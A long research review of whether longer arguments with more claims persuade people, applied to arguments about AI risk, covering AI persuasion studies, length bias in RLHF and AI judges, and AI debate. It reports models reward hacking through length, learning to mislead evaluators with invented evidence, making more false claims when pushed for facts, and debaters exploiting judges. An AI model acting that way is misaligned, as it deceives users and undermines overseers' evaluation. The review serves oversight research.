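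The topics differ too. A conspiracy theory often rests on a few pieces of supposed evidence, which participants had just described. Someone who believes the moon landing was a hoax because the flag appeared to wave may need only one fact, that a rod along the top held the flag out. After that, ten more facts may add little. A policy question usually has many considerations on each side, and no single fact settles it. Arguments about AI risk are probably more like policy questions in this respect, so extra claims may matter more there, but nobody has tested this.

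A rough calculation helps to compare the two explanations. Suppose the AI's 4.2-point loss in the debater experiment was due entirely to making fewer claims, and that each halving of the number of claims lowers the result by the same number of points. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so the AI lost about 2.6 points per halving. If the loss was instead due entirely to using fewer words, going from 294 words to 55 is about 2.4 halvings, or about 1.7 points per halving. These two rates give different predictions for the other comparisons.

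| Comparison | Predicted if claims matter | Predicted if words matter | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters after coaching, compared with before | +1.6 | +0.4 | +1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) |
| Restricted AI, compared with coached debaters | +3.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) |
| Short replies about conspiracies, compared with usual | −1.5 | −1.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Replies without evidence, compared with usual | −4.9 | −1.0 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

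Neither explanation fits every row. Word count doesn't explain why the AI did so badly without evidence, and the number of claims doesn't explain why the restricted AI only matched the coached debaters. The number of claims is the better explanation, because the row that doesn't fit it compares AI with people, who may have other strengths, such as judging what a particular listener cares about. The row that doesn't fit word count compares an AI with the same AI under a different instruction. But the predictions are crude. They assume that the delay before each reply had no effect, and the two teams counted claims in slightly different ways.

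The claims rate also fits a comparison between one message and a conversation. In a second experiment with GPT-5.2 and 903 people, Costello and colleagues found that a single message with about 19 claims reduced belief by 2.8 points less than a three-reply conversation with about 43 (the interval ran from 5.7 points less to 0.1 more). The claims rate predicts a difference of 3.1 points, while the slope from the 2025 experiments, a fixed 0.30 points per claim, predicts about 7. So extra claims probably have diminishing returns, at least on this topic.

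Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. The third possibility, and the only one that is clearly a bias, is that people treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, as the students with little at stake did in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment with three or nine arguments.

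The conspiracy experiments fit the second reason best. Across 1,963 conversations, each additional specific fact was associated with almost no change in belief (−0.003 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.09). Belief fell more when a higher share of the AI's claims were about what would follow if the theory were true, such as that thousands of people would have had to keep a secret for 50 years. These are correlations, and the AI may have listed more facts for people who were harder to convince. But they suggest that which claims the AI chose mattered more than how many it made.

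In the policy conversations, the AI's lead over human persuaders was about 7 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and about 5 points among those who knew more. Wood and colleagues' experiment showed a similar pattern, though there longer arguments clearly swayed only the least informed students.

### More claims, more mistakes

Asking for more facts made models less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and it judged 81% of the claims to be more accurate than not. But the instruction to use facts and evidence lowered that share from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The instruction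 was randomly assigned, so these drops can be attributed to it.

With that instruction, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. If it made 25 claims instead of 10, a person talking to it would hear roughly twice as many accurate claims (about 15.5 instead of 7.8) and more than four times as many inaccurate ones (about 9.5 instead of 2.2).

The researchers also used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. They contained 22 claims on average, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% inaccurate overall.

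The evidence is against the idea that models persuade by making things up. No experiment showed that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one large model to use fabricated information, and it became slightly less persuasive, though not significantly so. That is a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A simpler explanation for the inaccuracies is that a model that has to produce 25 facts runs out of accurate ones.

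Developers can also change a model without making it less accurate. Training on conversations that had persuaded people made openly available models 4.9 percentage points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same. By 2026, accuracy varied widely between models. In the experiments with debaters, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

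False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims alone. People's impressions of whether their partner had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

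### Is it reasonable to believe claims that nobody checks?

In commentary that appears in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argued that it is good news for human reasonableness if facts are what persuade people. It would be more worrying if flattery had worked best.

A person who hears 25 relevant claims from a language model, and knows that about four in five such claims are accurate, has learned something even without checking any of them. People routinely rely on unchecked claims from doctors, newspapers and encyclopaedias, and couldn't manage otherwise. Spending two minutes checking each of the 25 claims would add 50 minutes to a nine-minute conversation.

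But the number of claims is good evidence only if it depends on who is right. Suppose an advocate can usually find 20 good facts for a correct position and only 5 for a mistaken one. Someone who hears 20 facts then has good reason to think the position is correct. If a language model can find 20 for either position, hearing 20 is almost no evidence of which is correct, even if all 20 are true. The 2025 experiments included liberal and conservative positions on the same subjects, and the models argued for whichever one the researchers gave them.

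The person talking to the model can't easily notice this, because they hear only the claims for one side. They may also assume that the claims are as accurate as usual, but the instruction that led the model to make so many claims also made them less accurate. They can reason sensibly at each step and still become more confident in a false conclusion. The same would be true of someone who reads a chatbot's 25 reasons to expect an AI catastrophe, or its 25 reasons not to, without knowing how easily it could have written the other list.

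## Does training on human approval reward models for longer arguments?

Training on human approval can reward a model for writing more, even when the extra text adds nothing. In one experiment from 2023, nearly all of the measured improvement came from longer answers. Developers have since tried to correct this, and some have overcorrected, so training may now push a model towards longer or shorter answers. The research covers models answering questions, writing programs and arguing over detective stories, but not arguing about AI risk.

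### How a taste for length gets into a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already write passable answers. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The developers collect thousands of these choices and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, or reward. The developers then train the original model to write answers that score highly.

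A person with a minute to compare two answers on an unfamiliar subject may pick the longer one because it looks more thorough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that raters often struggle to evaluate complex answers. It describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking, which means getting a higher reward without doing the task better.

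The reward model usually learns from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. But the choices don't include people's reasons, so if the longer answer in each pair is usually also the better one, training can't distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't necessarily help.

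Suppose a reward model has learned to add 0.8 points for every 100 words. It scores a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

| Answer | Points for content | Points for length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Wrong, 300 words | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

On content alone, the formula gives the wrong answer a 27% chance of winning the comparison. Adding the points for length raises that chance to 65%.

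The final stage of training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually add a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is a model that gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward / β).

If the original model gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the gap of 0.6 points makes the wrong answer exp(6), or about 400, times as likely as the correct one. Training on the choices of raters who picked the long answer about two times in three would therefore produce a model that gives it almost every time. Real training tends to stop short of this optimum, but it also makes the long answer more likely.

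### What researchers found in 2023 and 2024

Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's benefit came from length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets. They then sorted its answers from before and after training into narrow bands of length and compared the rewards within each band. Any gain within a band must have come from something other than length.

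| Source of the preferences | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings of answers to general questions | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Upvotes on answers to technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Automatically generated preferences about conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% |

When its reward was based on people's ratings, the model raised that reward almost entirely by writing more. The technical answers were already close to the maximum length, so lengthening them could raise the reward less.

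The researchers also replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by how close they were to a target length. On general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for normal RLHF. For conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%.

Length alone doesn't explain these results, though. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on general questions and 52% in conversations, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained model's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting discouraged repetitive filler, so the model lengthened its answers by adding description. If so, rewarding length can also produce more information.

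The reward models learned little besides length from people's ratings of general answers. They predicted 61.5% of choices correctly. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that people didn't choose longer answers more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

A year later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to questions about long stories, and ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program. In the story task they tried two reward models, one trained for that task and one on people's general preferences between chatbots.

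| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 30% | 48% |

Approval rose while correctness hardly changed. In the story task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. This is evidence that training can favour persuasion over accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

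Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code for the story task and found that the training program cut the stories so short that the language model lacked the information it needed to answer in 86% to 88% of the examples. The reward model didn't see the stories at all, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. They reran the version with the general reward model, gave both models the full stories, and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with people.

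*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that many companies also have to cut texts short and that real raters don't have time to check a long article either.

Both results make sense if training teaches a model to be correct when the evaluator can check its answers, and to be convincing when the evaluator can't. It is still unclear how often ordinary training resembles the original experiment. Arguments about AI risk are a hard case because nobody can yet check their conclusions.

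### Length in current models

Standard methods still make answers longer if developers don't correct for it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, was trained against a reward model using GRPO, a common algorithm, its average answer grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A modified algorithm kept the average at 1,178 and still raised the model's score on a test of chat quality from 77.2 to 92.8.

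Reward models now vary more in how they treat length. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them on school mathematics. Each had to choose between a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or wordy (477 words). An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several newer ones were more likely to pick the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy than when it was concise. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

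Penalising length directly can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the side effects.

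The researchers attribute this to reward models responding to several superficial features at once. When developers stop rewarding one feature, training reinforces another. This may not help readers, since Steyvers and colleagues found that confident wording makes people trust an answer more, just as length does. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in this kind of training, and none came with enough evidence to rule out one bias replacing another.

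Training can also lengthen answers when no person rates them. Developers train models on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, where a program decides the reward. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a finding that the training algorithm GRPO has a built-in bias that makes answers longer in this kind of training, especially wrong ones.

These training experiments all used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so they don't show how much length matters in training the largest commercial models. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested finished assistants instead. They wrote 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough, such as a question about the capital of Australia, and counted the characters each model wrote beyond the minimum. The typical excess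 varied about tenfold across 76 models. This suggests that wordiness depends heavily on how developers build their assistants, although the test can't show which part of development causes it. We can also learn little from it about arguments, which have no obvious minimum length.

### Can debate expose a bad argument?

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models whose answers people can't easily check. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Developers can then reward the winning model. Pointing out the other's mistakes helps a debater win, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

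This depends on the assumption that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If it is, padding should be a poor strategy, because the opponent can tell the judge that the extra text adds nothing. The assumption could fail when an argument is so complicated that the judge can't evaluate it even with an opponent's help. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and one way to produce them would be to make an argument very long.

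There is some direct evidence for the assumption. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. The models won more often when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. However, when another AI model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated the ones that went against the debater's own view as higher in quality, particularly in clarity and relevance. A judge who picks the better-made argument may therefore sometimes favour a debater who doesn't believe what it is arguing.

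*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can win a debate regardless of the truth. Each of 369 people read a debate between two AI models about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. Some debates were unaltered. In the others, the researchers had made one of four kinds of rhetorical change to one side's arguments. Verbosity was one of the four. Half of the altered debates favoured the side accusing the real culprit, and half the side accusing an innocent suspect.

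The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but its interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so the true effect could be zero. None of the four kinds of change had a significant effect by itself, and they did not differ significantly from one another. With only about 80 people assigned to each kind, the experiment was too small to detect such effects or differences.

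The verbose arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so either the added length or the extra reason could have swayed the judges. The researchers kept an altered version of a debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and moved none away, and they replaced the versions that failed. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to arguments selected because they seemed to work, and a typical wordy argument may have a smaller effect.

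Speaking order mattered more than any of this. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

Liu and colleagues compared debates only with other debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge better with a debate than without one. They ran five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, which kept either side from winning through length alone.

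After reading a debate, people chose the right answer 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% beforehand. When a single AI model argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. These results support debate, but less strongly than the 16-point gain suggests, because the people who read debates started out less accurate and finished only about nine points ahead of those who heard from a single model.

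Groups did better still. When several people judged the same debate and voted, with the votes weighted, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate has also helped some AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, the critic made no difference. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

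The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and when the judge checked its objections. In pairings where the critic didn't help, judges tended to treat its view as one more opinion to summarise. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a proposed solution and one independent critique worked about as well as a full debate.

These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues', because a judge can be more accurate with a debate than without one and still be vulnerable to rhetorical tricks. The effects of training models to win debates matter more in the long run, because models would tend to learn any trick that works. Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026 that trained models with debate. In one, this reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method that used AI feedback. In the other, it made models more accurate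 at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### When the judge is a language model

AI models now do much of the judging that people once did. They supply preferences for training, score other models' answers on tests and act as judges in debates. If they favour long answers, that preference can spread even if no person shares it.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested this with tightly controlled changes in length. One model tried to persuade another to switch from correct answers on multiple-choice questions to particular wrong ones. The researchers varied what accompanied the persuader's argument, including its own reasoning, padding, or a repeated conclusion. The padding and the repeated conclusion were exactly as long as the reasoning, which averaged 362 tokens.

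| What came with the argument | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 66% |
| Meaningless padding | 62% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 71% |
| A different model's reasoning | 32% |

Meaningless padding had about four fifths of the effect of real reasoning. Increasing the padding from 20 tokens to 1,000 raised the success rate from 47% to 68%. This is clear evidence of length bias in the model that received it.

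Content still mattered, since reasoning from a different model made the message less persuasive than no reasoning, perhaps because it conflicted with the argument. The comparison involved only one pair of small models. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, which may have affected the rates. A human reader would notice meaningless padding immediately, so the size of the effect is not evidence about people.

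Larger models have shown a similar weakness. Borisov and colleagues describe earlier research in which GPT-4, as a judge, systematically preferred long answers even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right. Newer judges may do better, since models that reasoned before answering were harder to mislead in Zhao and colleagues' wider comparison, by about 3 to 10 percentage points on average.

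Adding a debate doesn't reliably make AI judges more accurate either. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. Using more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar AI judges, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

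Developers can also miss the problem if they use a biased AI judge. If a model learns to write longer answers and the model grading them favours length, the scores will rise whether or not the answers have improved. Singhal and colleagues used AI judges to measure win rates in their experiment, and warned that these judges might favour length themselves. The same bias could affect the result if developers used one AI system to assess another's long argument that it is safe to release, possibly without anyone reading the argument closely enough to notice.

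## Do arguments about AI risk change minds, and does their length matter?

Arguments about AI risk change some minds, mostly by modest amounts and mostly among people who are new to the subject. Nobody knows whether their length matters. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers randomly gave people a short or a long version of the same argument about AI risk. Participants in existing studies received anything from a few sentences to weeks of reading and debate, but the studies differ in so many other ways that we can learn little about length by comparing them.

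### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as the possibility that language models might interpret human values well because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience with the same questions before and after the event.

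The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to move further.

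| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the event, but afterwards the people who knew least tended to give the highest ones. This doesn't fit the explanation that the arguments work on newcomers and that everyone else has already accepted them, because the more experienced people should then have arrived with higher estimates. Perhaps people who stay with the subject also come across good replies, or perhaps newcomers who come to an event about a book with this title are unusually worried to begin with.

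Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only in the second survey, so people who had just heard many new and convincing ideas might have rated their earlier knowledge lower. That would produce some of the same pattern.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall rise. Kestin and Soares express this as a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose that a person who changes their answer moves up with probability 29/35, as happened here, instead of 1/2. The ratio is then

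(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700.

This figure is generous because the first hypothesis takes its probability from the data it has to explain. Averaging over every possible probability gives about 590, which is still strong evidence. But the ratio shows only that something pushed the answers upwards. It would be just as high if people had picked a higher range out of politeness to the speaker. The surveys were anonymous, which should have reduced that pressure, but no control group heard a different talk and answered the same questions.

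About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early, they may have been the least convinced. Participants had also chosen to attend, and their median estimate was already around 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The ranges add some noise, since a move from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points. The speaker and the interviewer wrote the study, and one of them had also written the book.

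People also became more confident in their estimates, especially newcomers, whose confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may well have, but Steyvers and colleagues' experiment showed that people can become more confident without judging any better.

### A few sentences at a time

In 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested much shorter arguments on a broader audience. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the group's four informal polls, which included about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest poll. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or take away much of its power. They then read one argument and estimated the chance again.

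Each argument is only a few sentences long. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out one of them in four steps: people will build AI systems that pursue goals of their own, they won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, they will make the systems highly competent, and so the systems will end up controlling the future.

In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. On average, the ten arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the arguments had any effect. With 500 people, those shares are roughly 100 increases and 75 decreases. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time.

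AI Impacts also included an eleventh argument as a control. It presented this argument as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument's only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although only two arguments did less to raise their estimates. People can thus find an argument compelling when it has no bearing on the conclusion, which is a reason for caution about such ratings, including those of the padded peer reviews.

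The argument that did worst was that experts give human extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%. Participants' average estimate was 24%, so one reader of the results suggested that many of them were learning that experts worried less than they did. Some lowered their estimates, perhaps rightly, although AI Impacts had written the argument as a warning.

In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, often after saying that they found the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from two later polls, including the largest, and estimates rose slightly overall with the shorter text. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing long and short texts about AI risk, and it suggests that the position the extra text argued for mattered more than its length. Palod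 and colleagues saw something similar when they added arguments against a model's answer. But AI Impacts changed the text between polls instead of randomly assigning people to versions, and the first poll was very small.

### Interviews and readings for experts

The earliest evidence on experts comes from Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Nearly all of the researchers had submitted papers to leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers were split on both.

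Five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. When Gates asked 58 of them during the interview whether they had changed their mind about anything, 24 said yes. These figures probably overstate the interviews' effect. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, and people may exaggerate a conversation's influence when the person they talked to is the one asking. Still, an interviewer can answer the particular objection a listener raises, which a report can't do, however long it is.

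*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* describes a later pilot study in which 28 machine-learning researchers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it. They preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers. Blog posts by one such researcher, Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first, and a talk by Carlsmith about power-seeking AI ranked last. Participants often complained about philosophical approaches and speculation, and asked for empirical evidence.

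Length doesn't explain this ranking. The researchers in the study watched 37 minutes of Carlsmith's talk and 48 minutes of one by Gates, which ranked near the top. But the organisers had chosen fairly short material, and everyone went through it in the same order. The study also measured what people liked, not how much each item changed their estimate of the risk.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) did look for changes in belief. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field found common objections to AI safety in transcripts of 42 of Gates's interviews and turned them into nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field then asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with each statement. The experts read one of four short texts, randomly assigned, and rated the statements again.

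Three of the texts were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that dealt mostly with other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *Wired* article about AI that did not discuss existential risk, served as the baseline. The experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. They became slightly more concerned overall, but the change was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the texts.

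Field suggests that experts have settled worldviews, which they defend or find hard to revise. That may be true, but only 87 people reached the second set of questions, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the effects of two texts would need to differ by about 0.85 of a standard deviation for the survey to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is a large effect, about the size of the length effect on Wood and colleagues' least knowledgeable students, so Field could easily have missed a moderate one.

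Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety worried less about it. Among those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems that outperform people), 41% thought that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it well. Field interprets this as a sign that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read it. If ignorance were the main problem, a good introduction should help. None of these introductions made a measurable difference, though five minutes of reading is a weak test. A few of the sceptics' comments suggest a different obstacle, the quality of the evidence. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from a graph. More text of the same kind would probably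 not have satisfied either.

### Months of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave participants far more time. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the risks of nuclear war, biological threats and AI. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, and 89 were experts in various fields. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for persuading others.

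*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median expert ended with a 3% chance of extinction due to AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. A later survey, described by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, asked people to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the estimate from the superforecasters who answered rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters had accepted that assumption, one of the main points in dispute, the experts would still have thought extinction about six times as likely.

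Karger and colleagues think this stubbornness is less puzzling if the participants, whose long-term forecasts could not be proved wrong for decades, were looking for support for what they already believed instead of weighing all the evidence impartially. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

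Another possible explanation is that no one took part in most of the debate. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that participants exchanged millions of words, but nobody can say how many of those words each person read. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled that most people's notes seemed hastily written and took effort to read, and that feedback usually took more than a week, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory. Another commenter gave the dropout rate as 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

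The institute's next project made that explanation harder to believe. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics, who in the tournament had put the chance of extinction below 1%, and 11 people who were much more concerned. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk, and most of them attended three hour-long sessions with experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Between calls, they argued on a forum.

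Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Even this narrowing overstates the effect of the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something that sounds like a lesson from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

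The disagreement doesn't seem to have come from misunderstanding, since by the end each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Many of the sceptics distrusted long chains of reasoning in principle. They argued that extinction would take many steps, each of them uncertain, and that theory shouldn't count for much without real examples. The concerned group gave more weight to arguments with several steps. One of its members said that to the sceptics "extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that it requires several things all to happen, while to the concerned non-extinction does. For readers like these sceptics, an extra step in an argument would be a reason to believe it less, so a longer argument might well persuade them less than a short one.

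The sceptics said they would become more worried if evaluators found an AI system with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But learning in 2030 whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, on average, and this was among the best questions the two groups could find. Part of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a range of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the other group's 40%.

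Rosenberg and colleagues picked people who disagreed strongly and could explain why, and the sceptics had already kept their views through the tournament. Such people are the least likely to change their minds. The project shows that weeks of argument can fail to persuade a well-informed opponent, but an ordinary reader with no firm opinion might respond quite differently.

The results so far don't show which group should have changed its mind, either. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of happening and experts 8.6%. But the two groups were about equally accurate across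 all the answered questions, and people's accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risk.

### What a test of length would need

Together, the results might suggest that an hour of argument changes minds more than a few sentences do, and that 80 hours doesn't change them at all.

| Who | What they read, heard or did | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 Americans | One short argument | Mean up by 1.3 points |
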